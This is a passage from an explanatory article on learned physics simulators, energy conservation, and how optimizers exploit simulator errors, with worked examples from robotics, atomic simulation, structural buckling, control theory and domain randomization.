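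These ratios make the problem look worse than it is. A frictionless pendulum's energy is constant, so the model's error is being divided by the tiny numerical error of the reference calculation. The predicted energy varied by about 0.023, which is less than 0.2 percent of the range of about 14 in the pendulums' starting energies, over recordings that last one second, or about half a swing. Each model was also trained only once. The study does establish that a low prediction error does not guarantee that a model conserves energy, and the gravity experiment shows how large the energy error can become later. The neural ODE's energy was off by 8 percent after 100 steps and by a factor of more than 10,000 after 1,000.

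Bukowski and colleagues also trained networks to find a conserved quantity without giving them a definition of energy. The output had to stay constant along each trajectory and differ between trajectories. For the pendulum and the spring, the output had almost no linear correlation with energy (R² below 0.001, where 1 is a perfect match). In these two systems, any exactly conserved quantity must be a function of energy, so the networks had found either a strongly distorted version of energy or a slowly changing quantity. Adding a weak reward for matching the known energy at the start of each trajectory raised R² to at least 0.996. A nearly constant output is therefore poor evidence that a network has found the physical energy.

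Accurate trajectories are not good evidence of the right force law either. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planetary positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force and searched for a formula that fit its outputs. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and several did not include the distance between planet and sun.

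The failure was partly due to the network's design. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the transformer received positions as labels for 7,000 separate bins, with no indication of which bins were neighbours. They used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs. Their network fitted ellipses to the orbits when it had a long memory of past positions, but developed an internal representation of Newtonian forces when they restricted it to the most recent ones.

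### Correcting energy drift in a video model

Correcting energy drift in a learned simulator might improve its predictions. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) tested this on DreamerV3, a network that compresses video into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. Bao trained three copies on video of a frictionless pendulum, with no physical measurements, then searched their internal states for a quantity C that stayed constant along each trajectory but differed between trajectories. In all three copies, C closely followed the pendulum's energy, with correlations between 0.967 and 0.975. The same search found no comparable quantity in three copies trained on a damped pendulum, which loses energy.

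While the network received real video frames, C stayed almost constant. Once it had to predict without new frames, C drifted. Bao therefore moved the internal state z part of the way back at every step:

z ← z − α (C(z) − C₀) ∇C / ‖∇C‖²

Here C₀ is the starting value, ∇C is the direction in which C rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0.4, the strongest setting, the prediction error over 50 steps fell by 2.9, 3.3 and 3.5 percent in the three frictionless models. Holding a randomly chosen quantity constant instead usually raised the error, with a median increase of 54 percent.

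The improvement is consistent but small. Bao also fitted C on the same trajectories used to measure the improvement, and in one of the three models 3 of 20 random quantities worked better than C. Still, the result is evidence that energy drift causes some of the prediction error. Most of the error remained after the correction, perhaps partly because energy determines how high a pendulum swings but not where it is in its swing at a given moment.

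### Overheated water and softened crystals

Conservation matters more in long simulations of atoms, where chemists now routinely use learned simulators. The networks learn the forces between atoms from slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Some learn an energy and compute the forces from its slopes, as a Hamiltonian network does. Others output the forces directly. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that this takes two to three times less computation and sometimes gives lower errors on benchmarks. But forces that are not the slopes of any energy can do net work on atoms that move around a loop, so a simulation can gain energy indefinitely.

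Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, compared the two approaches on liquid water. The direct network's force error was only about 30 percent higher, yet in a simulation with no outside source of heat, the water warmed by 7 degrees per trillionth of a second, enough to take it from room temperature past its boiling point in about ten trillionths. With the conserving network, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value.

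Removing the excess heat artificially did not fully solve the problem. In one simulation with a general-purpose direct network, the average temperature was only 1 degree too high, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold. Bigi and colleagues found a better compromise, which was to use the faster direct forces for most steps and correct them with energy-based forces every eighth step. The results were almost the same as with full conservation, and the simulation took only about 20 percent longer than with direct forces alone.

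Conservation prevents a simulator from gaining or losing energy without a physical cause, a failure that can ruin a long run even when every step looks accurate. This helps only if the real system also conserves energy, or if the simulator has correct terms for motors and friction. Conservation does not correct errors in the energy function, and a policy trained in the simulator would be subject to those errors too.

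Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, found such an error in three widely applicable atomic models. All three derive forces from a learned energy, but those forces were systematically too weak. In more than 90 percent of 229 materials, the highest vibration frequency came out too low. If the forces are 20 percent too weak, the atoms vibrate about 11 percent too slowly, yet energy is still conserved.

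Deng and colleagues traced the softening to training data in which most atoms were close to their resting positions, where forces are small. A correction based on a single additional quantum calculation removed much of it. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (2024) reports less softening in models trained on a broader dataset that includes atoms far from those positions. Further training on data from near the resting positions brought some of the softening back.

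## How optimization turns a model error into an exploit

The softened forces in those atomic models make crystals vibrate too slowly even when nothing is being optimized. An optimizer changes which errors matter because it compares many policies by their simulated scores, and every score contains some error. It is more likely to keep a policy when the error raises its score, so the winning policy's score tends to be too high.

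### What counts as an exploit

An exploit is a solution that gets its simulated score from a simulator error and loses that score in reality. To test for one, an engineer corrects the error in the simulator and scores the finished solution again without further training. If the score drops sharply, it depended on the error. Running the solution on the real system then shows how much of the score remains.

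A model error is not an exploit by itself. A simulator can use a friction coefficient of 0.8 instead of 0.5 for years without harm, as long as nobody asks for a motion that needs more than 0.5. A drop in performance on hardware doesn't make a solution an exploit either. The gallop that Tan and colleagues trained for their four-legged robot was somewhat slower on hardware than in simulation, but the robot still galloped, so the solution was robust despite the reality gap. There is a grey area between a reality gap and an exploit, and a practical test is whether the solution still beats, on hardware, the alternatives that the optimizer rejected.

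The optimizer needs no cunning to find an exploit, although the word suggests it. It receives only a total score, so it cannot separate the points due to good driving from those due to a wrong coefficient.

### A car on a circular track

A car laps a circular track with a radius r of 20 m, and its score is the lap time. Holding a car of mass m on the circle at speed v takes a sideways force of mv²/r. Only friction between the tyres and the road can supply it, and friction cannot exceed μmg. The highest possible speed is therefore

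v = √(μgr)

The simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.8, while the real road has one of 0.5.

| Speed (m/s) | Friction coefficient needed | Lap time (s) | In the simulator | On the real road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 0.41 | 14.0 | holds | holds |
| 9.9 | 0.50 | 12.7 | holds | at the limit |
| 12.5 | 0.80 | 10.0 | at the limit | slides off |

The lap time improves with speed until the simulated tyres slip, so the optimizer converges to 12.5 m/s, the limit set by the wrong coefficient. On the real road, the tightest circle the car can follow at that speed has a radius of 32 m. After 1.2 seconds, the car is 2 m outside its intended line.

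No conservation check would have revealed the error. The friction force points towards the centre of the track, at right angles to the motion, so it does no work and the car's kinetic energy stays constant. The force also supplies exactly the change in momentum that turning requires, and the angular momentum about the centre stays constant. The friction coefficient μ never appears in the energy balance, whereas for the braking block it appeared and then cancelled.

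Comparing the simulation with real driving at 9 m/s would not have revealed the error either. At that speed, the car needs a friction coefficient of only 0.41, so the simulated and real cars follow the same path, and a recorded lap fits every value of μ above 0.41 equally well. The error determines the outcome at the speed the optimizer chooses but has no effect on ordinary driving.

Whether the error leads to an exploit depends on its direction. If the simulator used 0.5 and the real road had 0.8, the optimizer would choose 9.9 m/s, and the car would stay on the track but take 2.7 seconds longer per lap than necessary. A policy that slows down whenever the tyres begin to slide would be a robust solution to the original problem, lapping in 10 seconds in the simulator and roughly 13 on the real road.

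### Why the winner's score is too high on average

An optimizer is likely to pick an inflated score even if the simulator's errors are as often unfavourable as favourable. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the effect simulation optimization bias. They treat the physical parameters as random. Let J(π) be the score of a policy π averaged over all the physics the robot might meet, and let Ĵ(π) be its average score in n simulators whose parameters someone has drawn at random. For any single policy, Ĵ(π) is right on average. For the winner it is not:

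E[ max Ĵ(π) ] ≥ max J(π)

The left side is the score the optimizer expects to report, and the right side is the best score any policy can really achieve. The proof is short:

1. Choose any policy π₀ before drawing the simulators. Whatever the draw, the highest simulated score is at least Ĵ(π₀), because π₀ is one of the candidates.
2. Averaged over all draws, the highest simulated score is therefore at least the average of Ĵ(π₀), which is J(π₀).
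3. This holds for every choice of π₀, including the policy that is really best.

Suppose ten policies would each earn 10 on the real robot, and the simulator's estimate of each is independently 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. The highest estimate is 12 unless all ten are too low, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The policy with the highest estimate therefore has an expected score of 11.996 in the simulator, but it earns 10 on the robot. With two policies, the expected highest estimate would be 11, and with one there would be no bias. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the expected highest estimate keeps rising with the number of policies, from about 13.1 for ten to about 16.5 for a thousand.

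The bias can also make the optimizer choose the wrong policy. Suppose one of the ten policies is really worth 11 and the other nine are worth 10, with the same errors of 2. Half the time, the best policy's estimate is 13 and the optimizer chooses it. In almost all other cases, its estimate is 9 and the optimizer chooses a policy whose estimate is 12. On average, the chosen policy's estimate is about 12.5 and its real value is about 10.5. Of this 2-point difference, 1.5 is the bias in the inequality above. The other 0.5 is what Muratore and colleagues call the optimality gap, the real performance lost by not choosing the best policy.

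Their own illustration uses an energy balance. A person sits in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, without knowing which, and wants to be thrown as low as possible. The only choice is how far to extend the spring. The height of the flight is

h = k(θ − x)² / (2mg)

where θ is the chosen extension, k the spring's stiffness, x its pre-extension, m the person's mass and g the local gravity. The formula sets the energy stored in the spring equal to the energy of the person at the highest point, so every simulated flight conserves energy exactly. The uncertainty is entirely in k, x and g. When Muratore and colleagues chose the extension from 30 randomly drawn planets, the best simulated result looked about 0.9 m better than the best achievable one.

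They also trained policies for two laboratory machines, a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that balances a pole. Each policy had 40 trials on the first machine and 10 on the second. Policies trained only on the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. One quadruped's best simulated gait also failed on the real robot. The bias would produce such failures, but they do not prove that a policy exploited a particular error, because a policy can also be so fragile that any change makes it fail. To distinguish the two, someone has to correct a suspected error and score the policy again, as in the test described above.

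### When there is only one simulator

The proof concerns an average over many possible simulators, but an engineer usually has only one, and the inequality allows that one to be pessimistic. If the car simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.5 and the road's is 0.8, the best simulated lap takes 12.7 seconds when 10.0 is possible, so the simulator's highest score is too low.

The proof also assumes that the estimates are right on average and that the real system is a typical draw from the same distribution. A simulator without a term for motor delay violates this assumption, because every draw leaves out the delay. The size of the bias depends on errors that differ between policies. If the simulator overrates all ten policies by 2 or underrates all ten by 2, choosing the highest adds no bias, and the expected winning score is 10.

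A weaker statement holds for any single simulator and needs no probabilities. Let J now be the score on the one real system, and let e(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π) be the amount by which the simulator overrates a policy. The optimizer picks π̂, but the policy that is really best is π*. Since π̂ won in the simulator, Ĵ(π̂) is at least Ĵ(π*). Rearranging gives

e(π̂) − e(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π̂)

The right side is the real performance lost by picking the wrong policy, so the simulator must have overrated the winner, relative to the best policy, by at least that amount. This is true even of the pessimistic car simulator. It scores driving at 9.9 m/s correctly but wrongly predicts that a car at 12.5 m/s will slide off, so it overrates the slower speed relative to the faster one. If a simulator's scores are off by the same amount for every policy, the error doesn't change which policy the optimizer picks, however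 large it is.

Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks on average as the number of sampled simulators grows, which is one argument for training across randomized physics.

### Optimized structures that cannot tolerate a flaw

Structural engineers encountered a related problem long before anyone trained robots in simulation. In 1972, J. M. T. Thompson argued that optimizing a structure can make it sensitive to small imperfections. Thompson and Hunt (1977), in *A bifurcation theory for the instabilities of optimization and design*, analyzed the problem using the mathematics of bifurcations, points at which one equilibrium splits into several.

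A slender column under a growing load stays straight until the load reaches a critical value, then suddenly bends sideways, or buckles. A structure with many parts can buckle in several ways, each with its own critical load. The lowest critical load limits the design, so an optimizer takes material that keeps the others higher and moves it to where it raises the lowest. It tends to stop when several critical loads are equal. Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, explain that different forms of buckling can then interact, which amplifies the effect of imperfections and lowers the load the structure can actually carry.

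Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, show a version simple enough to calculate. Their column is a rigid bar standing on a spring hinge, with a weight on top. It can fail by buckling or by crushing, and its cost is the strength of the material times the volume. What they call the "naive" optimum makes both failure loads equal to the load the column must carry. In the simpler of their two models, the load the optimized column supports at a lean of θ, as a fraction of the required load, is

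tanh(α(θ − θ₀)) / (α sin θ)

where θ₀ is the tilt the column had before loading. The number α is 80 for a column 20 times as tall as it is wide.

If θ₀ is zero, the column carries the full load. A tilt of 1 mm per metre of height reduces its capacity by 20 percent, and a tilt of 0.1 mm per metre reduces it by 5 percent. The loss grows with roughly the two-thirds power of the tilt. Doubling the strength of the material without changing the column's size would reduce the 20 percent loss to 14 percent, but it would double the cost, so the optimizer does not choose it. The analysis of the perfect column has correct arithmetic and balanced forces, but it wrongly assumes that the column is exactly upright. The cheapest design has no spare capacity to cover the loss from a tilt.

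Engineers can include this sensitivity in the optimization. Ferrari and Sigmund limit how steeply the load may fall once a structure has buckled, which reduces the effect of imperfections. But the optimizer then depends on the model's prediction of what happens after buckling, which can be wrong too. They show that, for a simple beam, one way of calculating strain predicts a falling load where the true load rises, and dividing the beam into finer pieces does not correct this error.

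Limiting the size of the flaws does not always help either. *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells* (2026) studied a simplified family of dents in thin cylinders and found that deeper or larger dents are not necessarily more harmful, and that no obvious single measure of size ranks them by their effect.

A designer who optimizes for robustness knowingly accepts a lower score in exchange for predictability, whereas the loss of performance from an exploit is unexpected. Liu, Xiao and Cirak (2025), in *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*, optimized a star-shaped dome of struts for robustness. They randomly distorted its shape many times, calculated the buckling load each time, and rewarded a high average and a small spread. Compared with the dome that had the highest average, the robust one had a 35 percent lower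 average buckling load and about half the spread. The robust dome is stronger only when imperfections take away more than about 70 percent of the other dome's average load.

### Optimal controllers without a safety margin

An equally clear example comes from linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a standard method in control theory for steering a system disturbed by noise. The engineer supplies a linear model of the system and a cost function for errors and effort, and the theory gives the controller with the lowest expected cost. That controller includes a Kalman filter, which estimates the system's state by combining noisy measurements with the model's predictions.

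If the controller could measure the whole state directly, it would be guaranteed to keep the system stable even if the motor delivered only half the force the model assumes. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such safety margin, however small, is guaranteed when the controller has to rely on a Kalman filter.

The proof is a counterexample, an unstable system with two state variables and one motor. Let m be the true strength of the motor divided by the strength in the model. The system can be stable only if

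m < 1 + 1/(df),  where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q sets how heavily the objective function penalizes deviations, and σ is the intensity of the disturbances. If both are 1, a motor 6 percent stronger than the model assumes makes the system unstable. If both are 100, 0.7 percent is enough. Raising q and σ further can make the margin arbitrarily small, so in this example a stricter demand for performance leaves less room for error.

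Doyle showed that optimality does not guarantee an LQG controller any stability margin, not that every such controller is fragile, so engineers have to test the margin of each design. The mechanism also differs from selection bias, because if the model is exactly right, the controller really is the best one and its score is accurate. If the simulated motor is 6 percent too weak, the controller becomes an exploit. It has the lowest cost in the simulator, but the real system moves further and further away from its target. The simulation would still pass an energy check.

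### Nine robots and a wall

The best-known exploit in simulated navigation is harder to classify. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) asked whether policies that do better in Habitat, a widely used navigation simulator, also do better on a real robot. The task was to drive to a point at a given distance and direction. The robot could move forward 0.25 m, turn 30 degrees or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the goal.

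The researchers placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room and scanned it in 3D to create a copy in the simulator. They trained nine navigation agents, each a neural network with its own combination of sensors and training conditions. Every agent drove five routes in three arrangements of obstacles, three times each, both in simulation and on the real robot. Of the 810 runs, the 405 on the real robot took about 40 hours.

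To compare the two sets of results, Kadian and colleagues introduced the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation, across agents, between simulated and real scores. A value near 1 means an agent with a better simulated score can be expected to do better in reality, while a value near 0 means simulated scores are almost no help in predicting real performance.

With the settings of a public 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. All but one of the agents succeeded in nearly every simulated run, while their real success rates varied widely. A major cause was how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall and kept going. The real robot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact.

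Kadian and colleagues then searched for the simulator settings that gave the highest correlation between simulation and reality, testing eleven levels of random motion error with sliding on and off. The best combination, sliding off and no motion error, raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844. It also raised the correlation for a second score, which also rewards short paths, from 0.603 to 0.875. On this second score, the number of agent pairs that changed order between simulation and reality fell from nine to five, out of 36.

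These correlations are uncertain because they come from only nine agents. A measured correlation of 0.844 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.97, and 0.18 with one from about −0.55 to 0.75. The researchers also picked the best of 22 settings using the same real runs they used to report the improvement, so their result has some of the selection bias that Muratore and colleagues describe. But sliding has an obvious physical explanation, so chance is unlikely to have produced the whole improvement.

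### Does sliding fit the definition?

Kadian and colleagues write that agents learned to cheat by sliding and that such policies "fail disastrously in the real world". Their results are milder than that. Only three of the nine agents had trained with sliding enabled. The table shows the average path-based score (from 0 to 1) for these three and for the other six.

| Test | Trained with sliding (3) | Trained without (6) |
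|---|---|---|
| Copy of the room, sliding on | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Copy of the room, sliding off | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Real room | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Other scanned buildings, sliding on | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Other scanned buildings, sliding off | 0.34 | 0.46 |

In this room, the three agents trained with sliding did slightly better on the real robot than the rest. But in the larger set of scanned buildings, turning sliding off lowered their scores by 44 percent. The other six agents' scores fell by 28 percent, although they had never trained with sliding and so can't have learned to use it. Part of the inflation therefore came from an error that helped any robot that touched a wall, and only the additional loss suggests learned exploitation. Even that is uncertain, because the three agents had also trained without random motion error, while the other six had trained with it.

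Sliding affected which agents looked good. With sliding on, the top agent scored 0.81 in the simulated copy of the room, and two of the agents trained with sliding followed at 0.80. On the real robot, the top agent scored 0.74 and those two scored 0.58 and 0.61. Without the top agent, a developer choosing by simulated score would have picked one of the two over an agent that scored 0.75 in simulation and 0.66 in reality. The two agents therefore count as mild exploits by the practical test of whether a solution still beats the rejected alternatives on the real robot.

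The scoring rule was also at fault. It measured a path by adding up the straight-line distances between the robot's positions before and after each command. If a robot slides 15 cm along one side of a box and 10 cm along the next during one command, it travels 25 cm, but the rule counts about 18 cm. The straight line passes through the box, so a path could appear shorter than the shortest possible one. This fault is in the score, so it would remain even if the simulator were perfect. Kadian and colleagues mention a purer example, in which simulated creatures meant to evolve walking grew tall and fell over instead. Falling over obeys real physics, so a tall machine could get the same score in reality.

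The path measure can't be the whole explanation, though, because the success rate does not use path length and its correlation was the lower of the two. Sliding inflated the success rate directly by letting a robot continue to the goal past an obstacle that would have stopped it.

Habitat's simulated robot was a cylinder that moved a set distance per command with no forces acting on it, so there was no energy balance to check. Adding one would not have removed the problem, because sliding along a wall is compatible with every conservation law. An object that hits a frictionless wall at 45 degrees without bouncing keeps 71 percent of its speed and half its kinetic energy. The other half becomes heat, and the wall supplies the change in momentum. The simulation was wrong mainly because the real robot was built to stop when it touched a wall, and also because real walls have friction.

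### A default setting five years later

Since Kadian and colleagues published their results, researchers have generally agreed to switch sliding off, but Habitat still has it on by default. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, checked six public codebases for simulated navigation. Five switched sliding off. The sixth, FGPrompt, left it on, which the researchers confirmed by running its code.

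FGPrompt had attracted attention because its small network, trained by trial and error only on the task of finding the place shown in a photograph, nearly matched DEBiT, a much larger network whose vision system had been trained in advance. Monaci and colleagues retrained both designs under identical conditions. With sliding on, the small network succeeded in 83.6 percent of episodes and DEBiT in 90.5 percent. With sliding off in both training and testing, the small network fell to 31.7 percent and DEBiT to 81.7 percent, which widened the gap from 7 points to 50. Anyone who compared only the scores with sliding on would have concluded that DEBiT's extra training hardly mattered.

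The small network kept some of its ability without the simulator error. When Monaci and colleagues took the network trained with sliding and tested it without, it succeeded in 54.6 percent of episodes. That was 29 points lower than with sliding, often because the network got stuck against obstacles, but 23 points higher than when the same network was trained without sliding from the start. Some further training without sliding raised its success rate to 65.7 percent. The researchers suggest that a robot that keeps getting stuck during training rarely reaches the goal, and so gets little practice at recognizing it. These tests, all in simulation, indicate that the same error can both inflate a score and make a task easier to learn, so a policy that has exploited an error may still be a good starting point for training in a corrected simulator.

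## Training against a range of simulated physics

The simulated car's lap speed of 12.5 m/s depends on a friction coefficient of 0.8. An optimizer that also tested that speed on more slippery roads would reject it. Domain randomization applies this idea by training one policy across many simulators whose physical parameters differ at random, so the policy cannot rely on any particular value.

### How domain randomization works

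In practice, the method has six steps:

1. Engineers build one simulator and calibrate it to the real system as well as they can.
2. They list the parameters they are unsure of, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, and give each one a range or a probability distribution.
3. At the start of every training episode, the program draws a value for each parameter and keeps it until the episode ends.
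4. The policy acts in that simulator, usually without access to the drawn values.
5. The optimizer adjusts the policy to raise its average score over all the draws.
6. The engineers run the finished policy on the real system without further training.

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, write the goal of step 5 as

θ* = argmax E[ Jₘ(π_θ) ],  with m drawn from p_φ

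Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, m is one simulator, and Jₘ is the policy's score in that simulator. The distribution p_φ has settings φ, such as the average and spread of each parameter.

Suppose a car on the circular track with a radius of 20 m scores its speed if it holds the track and zero if it slides off. The policy chooses one speed before the program draws μ uniformly from a range. The table shows the speed with the best average score.

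| Range of μ in training | Chosen speed (m/s) | Lap time (s) | On the real road (μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 only | 12.5 | 10.0 | slides off |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 10.8 | 11.6 | slides off |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 8.9 | 14.2 | holds |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | 7.7 | 16.4 | holds |

When the friction coefficient is drawn from a range of 0.4 to 0.9, a car at 12.5 m/s stays on the track in only one draw out of five, so its average score is 2.5. A car at 8.9 m/s stays on the track in every draw and scores 8.9, which makes the exploit a bad choice. But a range of 0.6 to 1.0 still produces a policy that slides off the real road, because the real coefficient lies outside that range. Every simulator in either range would pass a conservation check.

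Averaging does not protect against the worst case either. With the widest range, the best policy slides off the road in one draw out of seven, because driving slowly enough for the most slippery roads would lose more reward on all the others than it would gain on those.

### A term that no simulator contains

Randomizing a parameter helps only if the program has that parameter. Take the joint whose controller pulls it back with a torque of −Kq, using a reading that is 15 milliseconds old. If the simulator has no delay, the simulated joint settles for every positive K, whatever inertia and damping the program draws. The average score therefore does not push the optimizer to keep K low, however many draws it includes. On the real joint, which has a damping of 0.2 N·m·s/rad, the swings grow once K exceeds about 13 N·m/rad.

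The exact delay matters less once the simulator includes a delay term. If the program draws delays of up to 20 milliseconds, any K above about 10 fails in some of the draws, so the optimization favors values below that. Varying something else can occasionally compensate for a missing effect, but engineers can't count on it. Tan and colleagues applied random pushes to their simulated four-legged robot, but these did not make up for its missing delay and motor model.

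### Jakobi's envelope of noise

The idea is older than its name. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex bred robot controllers by simulated evolution, keeping and mutating those that scored best. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, proposed that a simulator could be crude and incomplete if it varied in the right way. He divided a simulator into the "base set", the modelled interactions between robot and surroundings that the behaviour needs, and "implementation aspects", everything else needed to complete the program, which has no basis in reality.

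Implementation aspects should vary so much from one trial to the next that a controller can score reliably only by ignoring them. The base set should vary about as much as the modeller thinks the model may be wrong, so that controllers learn to tolerate the error.

The simulation has to vary between trials as well as within them. *Noise and The Reality Gap*, by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, describes earlier experiments in which the simulated sensors and motors had more noise than the real ones. Some controllers evolved to use the extra noise and failed on the real robot. The noise was random from moment to moment, but it was present in every trial, so a controller could depend on it like any other feature of the simulation.

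Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator represented the junction by taking the robot out of one straight corridor after a set distance and placing it sideways in another. This left a wall behind the robot where a real junction would have an opening, so whenever its sensors reached that part of the wall, they returned high, low or random readings depending on the trial. The corridor's width varied from 13 to 23 cm, and the wheels had random speed errors that made the robot curve when it should have gone straight.

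Evolution took about four hours on a workstation and would have taken 17 months on a real robot. Jakobi then ran one evolved controller 60 times in real mazes 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. It turned the correct way every time, even though the narrowest maze was outside the training range. Sixty successes in a row are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5 percent.

The method's weak point is its first step, because someone has to notice each implementation aspect before randomizing it. Jakobi calls this the hardest part. Randomization also can't make every omission harmless. A robot can ignore the wall behind it, but every command it sends passes through its motors, so a motor delay belongs in the base set.

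### What theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, proved limits on how much a policy can lose when it moves to the real system. They define the gap of a policy π as

Gap(π) = V* − V^π

where V* is the best score any policy could earn on the real system and V^π is what π earns there. They assume that the real system is one of the simulators in the training set, though nobody knows which one, and that the optimizer finds the policy with the best average score.

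The central step of the proof is short. Let the set contain M simulators, all equally likely.

1. Suppose some policy loses at most C, compared with the best possible score, in every one of the M simulators.
2. Its total loss over all of them is then at most MC.
3. Domain randomization picks the policy with the highest average score, so the total loss of its policy is no larger.
4. A loss is never negative, so the loss in any single simulator, including the one that matches reality, is at most MC.

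If the real system is not one of the M simulators, step 4 puts no limit on the loss there.

The remaining step is to find a policy with a small C. Chen and colleagues construct one that first tries actions whose results differ between simulators, identifies which simulator it is in, and then acts as well as possible for that one. Such a policy needs memory to compare its actions with their results. On the track, a policy with memory could speed up gradually, detect when the tyres begin to slip, and settle just below that speed. Its lap time could come close to the real road's best of 12.7 seconds, compared with 14.2 seconds for a policy that fixes its speed in advance.

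For an episode of H steps, each worth at most one point, the gap grows no faster than the cube of the logarithm of H if the simulators are clearly different from one another. If some are nearly alike, it grows roughly with the square root of H. The gap per step therefore shrinks as episodes get longer. For example, a gap of √H points falls from a tenth of a point per step to a hundredth when H rises from 100 to 10,000. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can do better than √H in the worst case.

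These results describe how the loss scales and are too loose to certify a particular robot. The square-root bound is proportional to D·M^1.5, where D is the number of steps needed, on average, to get from any state to any other. With M = 100 simulators and D = 20, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is below the largest possible loss only for episodes longer than 400 million steps, or 46 days at 100 steps per second.

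The proof also requires that D be finite, so the system must be able to recover from every state. Without this condition, the gap can grow in proportion to H. A car that learns how slippery the road is by sliding off it, or a robot that breaks when it falls, does not meet the condition.

### Deciding when to stop training

Training on a limited number of random simulators leaves some of the selection bias described earlier, because the optimizer can fit its policy to the simulators it happened to draw. Muratore and colleagues designed an algorithm, SPOTA, that estimates how much a policy loses in this way and continues until the loss is small enough:

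1. Draw a set of simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw a new set and train a reference policy on it, starting from the candidate. Do this several times.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the reference's own simulators, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and subtract the scores.
4. Resample these differences many times to calculate an upper confidence limit on their average.
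5. Stop if the limit is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, start again with more simulators.

Only the reference policy has trained on the simulators used for the comparison, so the difference tends to overstate the candidate's true loss. This errs on the safe side, but it depends on good reference policies. If a reference policy trains badly, the candidate may outperform it in the reference's own simulators. SPOTA then substitutes a better reference policy or, if there is none, counts the difference as zero. The repeated training takes a lot of computation.

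Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on the two laboratory machines described earlier, the ball-balancing plate and the cart with a pole. The randomized policies succeeded in most cases, unlike those trained on a single set of parameters. EPOpt, an older method that concentrates on the simulators where a policy does worst, also transferred in most cases. The experiment is therefore good evidence for randomization but provides little evidence about whether SPOTA's stopping rule helps.

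SPOTA's confidence limit applies to new simulators from the same distribution. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee that a real machine is among them. All their policies lost more performance on the real cart than on the plate. The researchers suspect that the model omits an effect in the contact between the toothed track and the cart's worn plastic gear.

### A six-legged robot with sealed joints

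Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a clearer case of a missing effect in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained Saturn Lite, a six-legged robot weighing 32 kg, with conventional domain randomization, which varied the joints' inertia, damping, controller gains and motor strength, among other things. The real robot could walk backward but fell when it walked forward.

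Measurements on a lower-leg motor pointed to friction. Rubber water seals press on the joint and resist its motion with a roughly constant torque of 0.44 N·m. That is 0.98 percent of the motor's maximum torque, compared with 0.13 percent in the Go1, a widely used four-legged robot. Removing the seals reduced the friction by 70 percent. Hu and colleagues call this static friction, although their model applies the same torque to a moving joint.

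Varying the damping could not reproduce the effect of this friction. At 1 radian per second, the measured damping produces 0.07 N·m of drag, and the largest damping in the training range produces 0.08 N·m. Near standstill, damping produces almost no drag, while the friction stays at 0.44 N·m.

When the simulator used the measured friction from the start, the simulated robot learned to stand still, probably because early random commands were too weak to move the joints usefully. Raising the friction in small steps produced a policy that shook badly on the real robot. Drawing it at random from zero to 1.2 times the measured value worked, because some training episodes then had almost no friction, which let the robot learn to walk.

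Hu and colleagues compared three methods in a second simulator (Webots) and on the real robot. The learned motor model in the table is a neural network that predicts joint torque from recorded motion.

| Training method | In Webots | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Randomization without static friction | best of the three | walked backward, fell when walking forward |
| Learned motor model | behaved abnormally and failed | walked forward unsteadily, could not climb stairs |
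| Randomization with static friction | jittered and jumped, but climbed stairs | walked stably and climbed stairs |

The method that did best in Webots did worst on the real robot. Testing a policy in a second simulator, a common precaution, offers little protection if both simulators leave out the same effect.

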